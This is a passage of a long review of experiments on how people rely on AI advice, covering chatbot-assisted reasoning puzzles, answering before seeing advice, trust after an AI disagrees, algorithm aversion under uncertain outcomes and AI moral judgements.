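In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had access to the chatbot. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give a wrong one.

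These accuracy figures include puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot, so they understate the effect of consulting it. If access made no difference on those puzzles, consulting the chatbot raised accuracy by about 46 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 27 when it was wrong. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) attributes the smaller changes, 25 points up and 15 down, to consulting the chatbot, but they are the effects of having access to it. Wrong answers from the chatbot lowered accuracy less than right answers raised it because many people would have got the puzzle wrong anyway. Access to even this unreliable chatbot raised average accuracy from about 46% to 51%.

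Access also made people more confident (77.0% with the chatbot, 65.3% without it), and people who had faced more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. In the third experiment, which asked for a rating after every puzzle, confidence was about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports a similar pattern from another study. With AI advice, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, while accuracy fell from 27% to 9%.

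People who scored higher on a trust scale consulted the chatbot more and followed more of its wrong answers. But they filled in the scale after the puzzles, so their experience with the chatbot may have influenced their ratings.

### Time pressure, bonuses and feedback

In the second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, with 450, some could earn $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. In both experiments, everyone had the chatbot on every puzzle except one, placed at random, which measured how well they did alone.

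| Group | Correct when alone | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 46% | 93% | 80% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 47% | 80% | 75% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 33% | 67% | 72% |
| Experiment 3, no bonus or feedback | 42% | 88% | 80% |
| Experiment 3, bonus and feedback | 64% | 92% | 58% |

Shaw and Nave expected time pressure to increase reliance, but it did not make people consult the chatbot more or follow more of its wrong answers. People under pressure followed fewer of its right answers, perhaps because some ran out of time before typing them in. In a pooled analysis, surrender increased relative to successful correction under time pressure, mostly because of people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer but then failed to find the right one.

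Bonuses and feedback made people more selective. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and still accepted nearly all of its right ones. The bonus may have made them check more carefully, or the feedback may have taught them that the chatbot made mistakes. The same people received both, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The same people also became much better at solving puzzles alone, which makes it easier to spot a wrong answer. Wrong chatbot answers lowered accuracy, compared with working alone, by about 12 percentage points in the control group (from 42.4% to 30.7%) and about 19 in the bonus group (from 64.2% to 45.5%). The difference between the two drops could be chance, but there is no sign that bonuses and feedback reduced the harm.

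### Did conflict cause the deference?

These experiments don't show whether people who are torn between a quick and a considered answer defer to a chatbot. Shaw and Nave varied the chatbot's accuracy, not the strength of the conflict. All seven puzzles had a tempting answer, so there were no puzzles without one to compare them with. People also chose when to consult the chatbot, and they may have done so because they felt torn, had no idea of the answer, were curious or wanted to save effort.

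The published figures imply that people solved about 45% of the puzzles where the chatbot was set to give the right answer but they didn't open it. People working alone solved almost the same share, so participants don't seem to have saved the chatbot for puzzles they would otherwise have failed.

Another difficulty is that the chatbot's wrong answer was also the tempting one. Someone who had already thought "10 cents" would get the same answer from the chatbot, which would end any doubt she had. Only the right answer would have contradicted her. People who accepted the wrong answer may therefore never have felt any conflict.

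She may also have given that answer without the chatbot. Nobody recorded people's answers before they consulted it, so the 79.8% includes people who would have made the same mistake on their own. If consulting the chatbot when it was wrong lowered accuracy by 27 points, it turned a right answer into a wrong one in only about a third of the cases counted as following wrong advice. Most of the others would probably have been wrong anyway, though not always with the same answer.

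Another problem is that Shaw and Nave infer how people reasoned from the answers they gave. They count a person who consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer as having surrendered, and one who rejected it and answered correctly as having offloaded. But someone can think hard about a puzzle and still give the wrong answer. Of the consultations in which the chatbot was wrong, 73.2% counted as surrender, though people may have accepted the answer without scrutiny in far fewer.

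Shaw and Nave theorize that conflict or uncertainty normally prompts people to deliberate, and that a fluent, confident answer from an AI weakens the signals that would prompt them. On their account, people defer when they don't notice the conflict, rather than because conflict causes surrender.

Habit could also play a part. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials in which 1,222 people did tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People who lost access to an AI after about ten minutes did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Something similar could have happened over Shaw and Nave's seven puzzles, if consulting the chatbot early on made people less willing to struggle with later puzzles. The evidence for this is slight. On the one puzzle without a chatbot, the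 two control groups scored 46.9% and 42.4%, close to the 45.8% scored by people who never had one, although the samples were different.

Deferring could also have been reasonable. The participants did not know that the chatbot had instructions to fail, and Wharton Executive Education notes that deferring may be entirely rational on well-defined problems where an AI is more accurate than people.

Researchers could test what conflict contributes by adding puzzles without a tempting answer, such as Mata's cake and fruit, and matching them for difficulty with the puzzles that have one. They would need to collect a first answer to every puzzle and include some chatbot errors that differ from the tempting answer.

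### Making people answer first

If people defer because they never form a view of their own, a designer can require them to form one. Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people engage with a problem before they accept a machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with a task about nutrition. Some of their designs delayed the AI's advice, some showed it only on request, and some required people to give their own answer first.

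*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) reports that answering before seeing the AI's advice reduced over-reliance more than adding an explanation did, and also lowered people's reported trust. The fall in over-reliance does not show whether people also rejected more good advice. The paper also describes a later study in which veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often.

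Spillner and colleagues' own experiment had the opposite result. They recruited 300 people and analysed data from 298. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office, read the records of 15 students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. An AI predicted 11 of the 15 outcomes correctly. About half of the participants saw the AI's prediction with each record, while the others made their own prediction first, then saw the AI's and decided again.

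People who answered first had about 1.6 times the odds of agreeing with a wrong prediction. They also agreed slightly more with the AI's predictions overall, though this difference narrowly missed significance. Answering first therefore did not reduce reliance on either wrong or useful advice, and it had no overall effect on trust ratings. The participants received no bonus for accuracy, and the result for wrong advice depends on only four students.

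Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into a case became more open to the AI's view. But answering first can make an error harder to correct. If someone wrongly predicts that a student will graduate and the AI then agrees, the person has little reason to look again.

The last of three preregistered experiments in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such shared errors matter. The researchers asked 86 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. An AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. In one condition, people saw the AI's answer next to the photographs. In another, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs.

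The AI was wrong on 75 of every 1,000 decisions. People who saw its verdict from the start agreed with 21 of those errors. People who answered first agreed with 28 and were reliably less accurate on those decisions. In 19 of the 28 cases, they had already made the same mistake as the AI, so they saw no contradiction and never reconsidered. In the other 9, they changed a correct answer to match the AI's error. Counting only those 9 cases would make it look as though answering first greatly reduced over-reliance.

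On the 925 pairs that the AI judged correctly, people ended up rejecting the correct verdict in 40 cases when they answered first and in 56 when they saw the verdict from the start. Answering first therefore increased useful reliance, but it also increased agreement with the AI's errors. Kokje and colleagues conclude from their experiments as a whole that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. The final answers in this experiment showed the opposite pattern. Overall accuracy was about 93% with the delay and 92% without it, a difference that was not reliable.

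### Letting people ask for advice

In Kokje and colleagues' first experiment, people could choose whether to see the AI's verdict on some pairs of faces. The 80 participants asked for it on 26.5% of those pairs, and they agreed with it more often when they asked than when it appeared automatically. The researchers infer that people asked when they could not decide. This is some of the closest evidence that people who feel torn defer to a machine, but the researchers did not measure how torn participants felt, and participants may just have been unable to see a difference between the faces.

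Making the advice optional slightly reduced people's accuracy on pairs that the AI judged correctly, because they often went without advice that could have helped. It may also have reduced their reliance on wrong advice, since they were somewhat more accurate on pairs that the AI judged incorrectly, but this improvement was not reliable.

In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict. On half of the pairs, they could ask how similar the AI had rated the two faces. They asked on only 12.6% of those pairs, and when they did, they agreed with the verdict less often than usual. The researchers think people asked for the rating when they doubted the AI rather than themselves. Those doubts were often misplaced, because when the AI was right, people who asked for the rating were less accurate than people who did not.

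### Disclaimers, highlighting and hints

Designers can also make people think by changing the advice itself. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to each answer two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two glass jars. Everyone answered before seeing advice from GPT-4o, so the experiment can't show the effect of answering first.

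A control group saw advice consisting of an answer and a short explanation. A second group saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw it with coloured highlighting on words that the model had given a low probability. The last group received only hints, which gave an argument or calculation without the final answer.

The table shows how often people followed advice when it differed from their first answer. Advice was "helpful" if it was better than that answer and "unhelpful" if it was no better. For the jars, any move towards the advice counts as following it.

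| Advice | Logic: helpful | Logic: unhelpful | Jars: helpful | Jars: unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| With a reminder | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| Hints only | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

On the logic questions, highlighting and hints reliably reduced how often people followed unhelpful advice. People also followed helpful advice less often, but that drop could be due to chance. The reminder was the only change that reliably improved the balance between following helpful and unhelpful advice. That result is fragile because it appeared in only one of the two tasks (p = 0.04) and Bo and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. They also warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see every day.

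On the jar problems, hints reduced both mistaken and useful reliance on the AI by similar amounts. People had to finish the calculation themselves to find out what number the AI was recommending, and many apparently kept their first guess instead. The effort-avoidance account predicts this for people who already have an answer.

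## What happens when the machine causes the conflict by disagreeing?

If the doctor is fairly sure of a fracture and the AI tool marks the X-ray as normal, she could lose confidence in her reading, trust in the tool, or both. In experiments, people usually trust an AI less after it contradicts them, but they often still move towards its answer.

### What one disagreement reveals

Suppose the doctor does not know how accurate she or the tool is. Each may be right on either 90% or 60% of films. She thinks all four combinations are equally likely, and her errors are independent of the tool's.

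| Doctor | Tool | Chance that they disagree on a film |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | Good | 18% |
| Sharp | Mediocre | 42% |
| Rusty | Good | 42% |
| Rusty | Mediocre | 48% |

After one disagreement, the chance that the tool is good falls from 50% to (18 + 42)/(18 + 42 + 42 + 48), or 40%. The chance that she is sharp also falls to 40%. If she had already known that she was sharp, only the first two rows would apply, and the chance that the tool is good would fall to 30%. If she had instead known that the tool was good, the chance that she is sharp would fall to 30%. The same disagreement can therefore reduce one person's trust in the tool and another person's self-confidence, depending on what each believed before.

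People seem to judge advisors by agreement when nobody tells them who was right. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) briefly showed people two boxes of dots and asked which held more. People rated their confidence, heard an advisor's opinion and answered again. Half of the 46 people in the first experiment never learned whether their answers were right, but they still valued accurate advisors more. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people weight each disagreement by their own confidence, so it counts heavily when they feel sure and hardly at all when they are guessing. The advisors appeared as photographs and recorded voices of people, so the result may not carry over to machines.

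Simply counting disagreements makes a good advisor look worse than it is. If a person is right with probability a and an advisor with probability b, and their errors are independent,

agreement rate = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Someone who is right 70% of the time, roughly the level in this experiment, would disagree with a perfect advisor on 30% of questions. She would agree with an advisor who is 80% accurate on 62% of questions, and with one who is 60% accurate on 54%. A 20-point difference in accuracy therefore produces only an 8-point difference in agreement, which is hard to notice in a short experiment.

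Shared mistakes cause the opposite problem. An advisor that tends to make the same mistakes as the doctor agrees with her when both are wrong, so it seems better than it is. In the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, this happened to the people who had made the same mistake as the AI before they saw its verdict.

### How much trust people lose

*When AI advice agrees or disagrees with human judgment* (Yang, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence, from four experiments with 859 physical education teachers, coaches and senior students. Participants read a scenario, such as an alert about a sports injury, and gave their own judgement. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI, that agreed or disagreed with their judgement, and gave a final one.

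In the first study, with 168 people, trust in the AI averaged 4.31 after disagreement and 5.42 after agreement (d = 1.061, a gap of just over one standard deviation). If the ratings follow bell curves, a random person from the agreement group would trust the AI more than a random person from the disagreement group about 77% of the time.

The second study, with 187 people, used a new scenario and found a similar gap in trust, of 1.04 points. Self-efficacy, defined here as people's belief that they can weigh up conflicting information and reach a workable decision with the AI's help, was 0.687 points lower after disagreement. Both results are what we would expect if disagreement made people unsure of themselves and of the AI. But self-efficacy is broader than confidence in one's first answer, so the study does not show how far people came to doubt that answer.

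In the third study, 261 people filled in a questionnaire about psychological resilience at least two days before the experiment. Disagreement lowered self-efficacy by 0.89 points among people one standard deviation below average in resilience, but by only 0.34 points among those one standard deviation above. The more resilient people may have coped better, or they may have stayed more confident than they should have.

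Every group in Yang saw advice, so some of the gap in trust may come from agreement raising trust. In the doctor example, agreement would raise the chance that the tool is good from 50% to 56%, while disagreement would lower it to 40%. More than a third of that 16-point gap comes from agreement.

The experiments have other weaknesses, most of which Yang acknowledges. The cases were hypothetical, and most outcomes were self-reported. The scenarios had no established right answer, so nobody can tell whether people who lost trust in the AI had good reason to. In the first study, participants rated their trust after rating how far the AI had agreed with them, which may have hinted at the study's purpose. The surviving records do not show how Yang assigned people to groups. Yang checked whether people noticed the disagreement, but not whether they felt torn.

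People may react in much the same way when a human tells them something unexpected. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, asked 1,502 American adults to judge advice given to fictional patients. The advice supposedly came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Some of it matched common expectations, such as cutting saturated fat to lower cholesterol. The rest was accurate but counterintuitive, such as including full-fat dairy while cutting carbohydrates.

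On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the credibility of the intuitive advice at 3.46 and of the counterintuitive advice at 3.12. They also found the human nurse's advice more credible (3.53) than the AI nurse's (3.13) or ChatGPT's (3.21). But the drop in credibility for counterintuitive advice did not differ reliably between the three sources. A machine that gives unexpected advice seems to lose credibility because the advice is unexpected, and a human nurse loses about as much.

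Interviewed in *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026), Landrum calls this a clear example of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. That may be too harsh, because people with some medical knowledge should expect poor advisors to contradict that knowledge more often than good ones, which makes doubting surprising advice partly reasonable. Participants gave no answer of their own before reading the advice, so some may have agreed with the recommendations that were meant to be counterintuitive. In that case, the true penalty for contradicting someone would be larger than the one measured.

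### What makes the loss larger or smaller

Giving a reason helps a great deal. In Yang's fourth study, 243 people saw the AI's recommendation either alone or with a rationale.

| | AI agreed | AI disagreed | Difference in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 5.26 | 4.45 | −0.811 |
| Rationale | 5.24 | 5.06 | −0.182 |

The rationale made almost no difference to trust when the AI agreed. When it disagreed, the rationale removed most of the loss of trust, and the remaining 0.182-point loss could be due to chance. This makes sense, because people don't much need an explanation for something they already believe.

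It is less clear whether the reasons have to be good ones. Landrum mentions an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, in which people were more willing to let someone jump the queue at a copying machine if that person gave any reason, even "because I have to make copies". If an AI's rationale works the same way, it would protect trust in wrong advice as much as in right advice. Researchers could test this by adding a group that receives an empty rationale, such as "this recommendation reflects the available data".

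In the experiment with 432 employees, Ansari and Ghasemaghaei also varied whether the AI's goals were cooperative or competitive with the employee's. Disagreement produced more dissonance when people saw the AI as a competitor and when the decision was critical. In critical decisions, disagreement with a competitive AI produced more dissonance than disagreement with a cooperative one, but in less important decisions the levels were similar.

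Dissonance in turn was associated with lower epistemic motivation, the desire to understand a problem accurately, and with greater aversion to the AI. This doesn't fit well with the idea that conflict makes people think harder. If a doctor feels that a tool could replace her, being contradicted by it may make her less inclined to study the reasons for its advice.

*Cooperator or Competitor?* (Ansari, 2025), a doctoral thesis with two experiments and 759 participants, found that an AI's high capability increased dissonance when the AI was a competitor. When the AI was cooperative, speed and confidence in its predictions reduced dissonance. A hospital that advertises its new tool as fast and sure could therefore reassure doctors who expect the tool to help them and unsettle those who expect it to replace them.

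People were also harsher on counterintuitive advice when the stakes were high in the study by Landrum and colleagues. The credibility gap between intuitive and counterintuitive advice was 0.20 points for a question about diet and 0.48 for one about chest discomfort. But the counterintuitive advice about chest discomfort was to treat it as acid reflux instead of going to hospital. If that advice is wrong, the patient could die, while an unnecessary hospital visit only wastes an afternoon. People may have marked the advice down because a mistake would be so dangerous, even if it clashed no more strongly with their expectations than the diet advice did. The study had only one scenario at each level of risk, so it cannot separate these explanations.

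Another factor is whether the person can refuse. In *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation*, Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues (2023) had people control a simulated smart home with an on-screen phone. In a typical conflict, the user turned on the lights and the house turned them off again to save energy. Depending on its level of automation, the house only carried out commands, offered information and suggestions, asked permission before acting, or acted on its own without telling the user.

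Halvachi and colleagues received 324 responses, but their statistics cover only 128 people, apparently because they discarded the rest during quality checks. Trust averaged 6.30 in scenarios with little or no conflict and 5.70 in those with a lot. The effect of conflict depended on the level of automation (F(3, 112) = 7.19, p < 0.001), and the researchers conclude that conflict damages trust more when automation is higher.

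The detailed comparisons support this only in part. When there was little conflict, people trusted the fully automatic house about as much as the one that only obeyed, but when there was a lot, they trusted it reliably less. They trusted the house that asked permission less than the obedient one when there was little conflict, but not reliably less when there was a lot. The design also included high-conflict scenarios for the obedient house, though it is hard to see how a house that only carries out commands could contradict its user.

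The experiment is a poor guide to how people respond to advice. Users of the fully automatic house could not overrule it to keep the lights on, whereas a doctor can overrule a mark on an X-ray. They may have lost trust because they lost control, without disagreeing about what was true. The researchers also measured trust and acceptance with questionnaires, so users had no chance to show whether they would rely on the system.

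### Following advice against one's own judgement

Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, found that people followed an AI's advice even when it contradicted both the available information and their own assessment. This often left them worse off and had undesired effects on other people.

*Overtrust in Algorithms*, a conference abstract from the same team (Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner, 2023), describes the planned design. Two players meet for one round of a money game. The first either keeps an endowment or hands all of it to the second, which triples it. The second then keeps everything or returns half. With a €10 endowment, a first player who hands it over ends up with €15 or nothing, so handing it over pays on average only if the partner returns half more than two-thirds of the time.

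In one round, the first player receives advice, supposedly from an expert or an AI, based on the partner's past decisions. If the partner has usually kept the money, advice to hand it over contradicts the partner's past behavior. The researchers planned to identify such counterintuitive advice by asking players about their intuitions and by observing a control group that received no advice. The players had no experience with the advisor, and so no track record to justify preferring its view to their own.

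Voorter reports that people in Klingbeil's experiment followed ChatGPT more often than human advisors, including experts. Voorter's own small study of a simplified version found no difference between advisors. Because players in Klingbeil's experiment had money at stake, their choices are stronger evidence of reliance than ratings of trust. Klingbeil and colleagues call it overreliance when people follow advice against the evidence and their own view, which is broader than following advice that turns out to be wrong. But nobody could know in advance what the partner would do, so a player who thought the AI had spotted a pattern in the partner's moves might have followed it for a sensible reason and still lost money.

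Yang's first study, which recorded behaviour as well as trust, found a similar pattern. People whom the AI contradicted trusted it much less than the other group did, but they still moved nearly half the distance to its recommendation, giving it an average weight of 0.478. That is more than the 30–35% that Logg and colleagues describe as typical, although the tasks were very different.

People gave the AI's advice more weight when it agreed with them (0.619), but this doesn't show that disagreement reduced reliance. The weight is the distance people moved divided by the gap between their first judgement and the advice. In pretests, Yang aimed for a gap of about two points in the disagreement group, so those people moved by roughly 0.96 points. The gap must have been smaller in the agreement group. If it was half a point, a weight of 0.619 means a move of only 0.31 points, about a third as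 far.

Schmitt, Wambsganss and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Trust Reliance Paradox?*, also found a gap between how much people said they trusted advice and how much they relied on it. In an experiment with 156 people, participants trusted an algorithm's incorrect advice less, yet still adjusted their answers to it. Information about the system's accuracy raised trust and reliance when the advice was incorrect and lowered both when it was correct. Incorrect advice doesn't always contradict a person, though, since they may have made the same mistake as the machine.

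### Why trust can fall while people still comply

These results are mostly compatible because the experiments tested different things. Yang compared an AI that disagreed with one that agreed, while Klingbeil and colleagues looked at what people did with AI advice that contradicted their own view. A person can lower her opinion of an AI when it disagrees with her and still think it more likely to be right than she is.

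Suppose again that the tool is equally likely to be good (right on 90% of films) or mediocre (right on 60%), so on average it is right on 75%. The doctor leans towards a fracture, but the tool marks the film as normal.

| How sure the doctor was of a fracture | Chance that the tool is good, starting from 50% | Chance that the tool is right about this film | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 47% | 67% | Normal |
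| 70% | 43% | 56% | Normal |
| 80% | 37% | 43% | Fracture |
| 90% | 30% | 25% | Fracture |

The second column uses the same calculation as the earlier example of a doctor who was 95% sure. In the 70% row, the chance that the tool is good falls to 43%, but the chance that it is right about this film is 56%, so the doctor should follow its advice here even though she should trust the tool less than before.

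She does best to switch to the tool's answer if her confidence in her own is below 75%, the tool's average accuracy, and to keep her own if her confidence is above that. In the first two rows, she should switch even though her trust in the tool should fall. Experimenters who contradict people mainly on questions those people are unsure about should therefore expect lower trust together with a good deal of compliance, even from people who reason perfectly.

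Lee and Moray's rule that people use automation when they trust it more than themselves also leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a contradiction lowers someone's trust in a tool from 8 to 6 out of 10 and her self-confidence from 7 to 5. She still trusts the tool more than herself, so she still relies on it. Yang's finding that trust and self-efficacy both fell makes this plausible, although the two scales measure different things, so their scores can't be compared directly.

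People may also follow the machine's advice for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as wanting to share the blame. The existing experiments can't rule this out, because none measured trust, self-confidence and perceived responsibility separately in people making real decisions.

Researchers need to look at later questions to find out whether lost trust eventually reduces reliance, because people have nothing to switch to when the AI agrees with them. A better experiment would have the AI contradict one group on ten films and agree with another group on the same ten, then give both groups identical advice on new films. Brain responses could show whether people noticed the contradictions, but only ratings and later choices could show whom they blamed. The small study of 55 expert users came close to this test and found no reliable drop in later acceptance.

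### When lower trust is reasonable

The last column of the table is right only if the doctor's confidence is accurate. Suppose she feels 90% sure but is right on only 70% of such films. She will estimate a 30% chance that the tool is good when it should be 43%, and she will keep her own reading when she should switch to the tool's. An overconfident person loses too much trust in the tool each time it contradicts her, and if she never learns the true diagnosis, she has no way to notice.

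The doctor should lose much less trust in a tool with a long record. If she has seen it perform well on thousands of films and is 99% certain that it is good, a contradiction should lower her certainty only to about 98%, even when she is rightly 90% sure of the fracture. She may still overrule the tool on this film, since good tools make mistakes. Her reliance then changes but her trust hardly does, the reverse of what happens when she is unsure.

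Making people more suspicious of AI in general does not replace judging each disagreement. TRR 318's *Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes two image-classification experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, in which the AI's advice got worse as the task went on. Asking participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse. A general warning lowers trust in the AI's correct answers as well as its mistakes, and it gives a doctor no new information about the film she is reading.

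## Does it matter whether the uncertainty lies in the outcome, the moral question or the machine?

People who doubt their own answer usually follow a machine's advice more. But a doctor can also be unsure because the outcome depends on chance, such as how many patients will arrive tonight. She may face a moral question, such as who should get the last bed, or use a tool that reports its answer as uncertain. Researchers have studied all three, but they varied the uncertainty or the source of the advice, not how torn people felt.

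### Unpredictable outcomes

Even the best possible forecasting algorithm will often be wrong when chance plays a large part in the outcome. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) report nine studies with 4,820 participants, in which people were less likely to use the best possible algorithm when outcomes were harder to predict.

Dietvorst and Bharti explain this by diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. In an example from Chicago Booth, the gap between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the gap between being off by 10 and off by 12. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People’s Preferences for Predictions*, expresses the idea as a penalty:

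penalty = error^α, with α between 0 and 1

If α is ½, the penalty is the square root of the error. Increasing the error from 0 to 2 then adds 1.41 to the penalty, while increasing it from 10 to 12 adds only 0.30.

Suppose a hospital wants to forecast how many patients will arrive each night. An algorithm is off by about the same amount each time, while an experienced nurse is sometimes exactly right and sometimes far off.

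| Nights | Forecaster | Errors | Average error | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Algorithm | Off by 1 every night | 1 | 1.0 |
| Predictable | Nurse | Exactly right on 50% of nights, off by 9 on the rest | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Unpredictable | Algorithm | Off by 4 every night | 4 | 2.0 |
| Unpredictable | Nurse | Exactly right on 40% of nights, off by 9 on the rest | 5.4 | 1.8 |

The algorithm has the smaller average error on both kinds of night. But a manager who feels errors this way would choose the nurse on unpredictable nights, although her accuracy falls too, because the algorithm goes from nearly right to clearly wrong, and the penalty rises fastest over that range. If the manager squared the errors instead, as many statistical models do, the algorithm would be much the better choice on those nights, with an average squared error of 16 against the nurse's 48.6.

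In one of the experiments, people chose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. They chose their own more often as uncertainty rose, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. They gave more weight to their belief that their own predictions were more likely to be perfect. The nurse in the example really is exactly right more often than the algorithm, but someone who wrongly believes this about herself accepts larger errors for no benefit.

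Dietvorst's later work suggests that people aren't simply confused about averages. He told 250 people how many spotted petals each of 35 flowers had, from none to five, and asked them to predict the number for the next flower. The mean was 3.2 and the most common number was 5. About 68% predicted 5 or very close to it. An algorithm built to minimise squared error would predict 3.2, which can never be exactly right. In two similar studies, people who were better with numbers were more likely to predict the most common value.

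A designer could therefore make an algorithm more attractive by having it predict the most likely outcome, though its average error would be larger. Improving the algorithm in other ways may not be enough. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* quotes Dietvorst and Bharti's conclusion that waiting for better technology will not persuade people to use algorithms in domains where outcomes depend partly on chance, since no algorithm can remove that chance.

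### Ordering bread with an AI

In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024) found that people relied on an AI more when outcomes were unpredictable. The 609 people in their analysis ran an imaginary bread shop and decided how many loaves to order each day. Demand varied between 450 and 550 loaves in one market and between 50 and 950 in the other, but nobody told participants these ranges.

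In each of 30 rounds, 516 of the participants entered an order, saw the AI's recommendation, and then either kept their own number or adopted the AI's. The rest had no AI.

| | Predictable market | Unpredictable market |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which people followed the AI | 37.5% | 48.3% |
| Trust in AI before, from 1 to 7 | 4.41 | 4.47 |
| Trust in AI afterwards | 4.82 | 3.82 |

People in the unpredictable market had more to gain from the AI. Following it every time would have raised profits by about 27% there and 3% in the predictable market, where any sensible order was already close to the best one. Participants' bonuses also depended on profit, so being exactly right on a given day may have mattered less to them than to Dietvorst and Bharti's participants.

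People in the unpredictable market may have relied on the AI more but trusted it less because the two measures cover different periods. The 48.3% is an average over all 30 rounds, while people rated their trust at the end of the experiment. According to the researchers' statistical model, the gap in reliance between the two markets shrank by about 1.1 percentage points per round. The model implies that people in the unpredictable market followed the AI about 27 points more often than people in the other market in the first advised round, and about 5 points less often in the last. Their reliance had probably fallen by the time they rated their trust.

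A straight-line model may fit the last few rounds poorly. Still, the decline brings the result closer to Dietvorst and Bharti's, because people relied on the AI less as they saw it miss. Altintas and colleagues suspect that participants judged the AI by how close its advice came to each day's demand, although it was designed for long-run profit.

Explaining the AI did not make people rely on it more. People who learned both the reasons for its design and the steps of its calculation followed it in 35.7% of rounds, compared with 45.2% for people who got no details. The researchers think that seeing the calculation made people believe they could do better themselves. People who saw the AI's running profit beside their own trusted it more (4.84, compared with 4.09 without details) but did not follow it reliably more often. The researchers recruited that group four months after the others, so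 it may have differed in other ways. The explanations affected reliance about equally in both markets.

### Moral questions

A bread seller learns at closing time what the demand was. Nobody ever gets such an answer to a moral question.

*When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?*, the researchers' own account of two experiments, is about an employee who refuses to help a colleague with a reputation for being uncooperative. Some people might see the refusal as fair treatment of a free rider, and others as vindictive. Most participants rated it close to neutral. The researchers wanted a case like this because people with a firm opinion might accept or reject an AI's judgement based only on whether it matched their own.

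In the first experiment, participants saw either a human or an AI manager call the refusal good or bad. How far they accepted the judgement did not differ significantly between the two managers. They were somewhat less accepting of negative judgements from either.

In the second experiment, participants saw two evaluators disagree about whether the refusal was good or bad. The evaluators were a human and an AI, two humans or two AIs. People preferred the AI's judgement to the human's only when the AI approved of the refusal and the human condemned it. They had no clear preference when the human approved and the AI condemned it.

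The researchers tentatively suggest that a human manager who approves of the refusal may seem to endorse retaliation, while an AI that approves of it may seem to be applying an impersonal rule. They did not measure what participants thought the evaluators intended.

Two small preferences could produce the same pattern. Suppose people slightly favour the kinder judgement and also slightly favour the AI. When the AI approves and the human condemns, both preferences lead people to side with the AI, and the combined effect may be large enough to detect. When the roles are reversed, the two preferences cancel out. With two humans or two AIs, only the preference for kindness remains, and it may be too small to detect. A significant result in one arrangement and none in the others therefore doesn't rule out this explanation. To do that, the researchers would have to show that the AI's advantage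 over a human is reliably larger for approval than for condemnation.

Everyone in these experiments judged the same ambiguous act, so the results cannot show whether moral uncertainty makes people more willing to accept an AI's view. Testing that would require a clear-cut case for comparison, such as an employee who refuses to help a generous colleague. A neutral rating is also weak evidence that someone felt torn, since some people may have thought the refusal too trivial to judge. Finally, the experiments measured acceptance of a manager's verdict only as an attitude, without requiring anyone to act on it.

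Delegation is closer to reliance. Hüholt (2026) reports that demand for delegating a moral decision was significantly higher when the delegate was an AI than when it was a human. This result also compares advisors, not levels of uncertainty.

Venerina and colleagues tested whether advisors could change people's moral choices. Participants answered 18 dilemmas, and in 12 of them the advisors gave answers that went against generally accepted norms. One group heard the answers from six actors on a video call. Another heard them from a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI, and a third heard the same kind of voice add a sentence or two of reasons.

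The researchers measured conformity by how far people's answers were from a set of "predicted" answers, so a lower score means more conformity. Scores averaged 1.12 with the human group, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave only answers. People conformed reliably more to the AI that gave reasons than to the one that gave only answers, and about as much as they did to the human group.

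The predicted answers were presumably the scripted ones, which the researchers wrote to oppose those of a control group that received no advice. The paper says that the predicted answers came from the control group itself, but a low score would then mean that people had resisted the advisors. The interviews fit the first reading. One participant who heard only the AI's answers said, "I am unquestionably superior to AI", while several who heard its reasons described it as a helpful guide.

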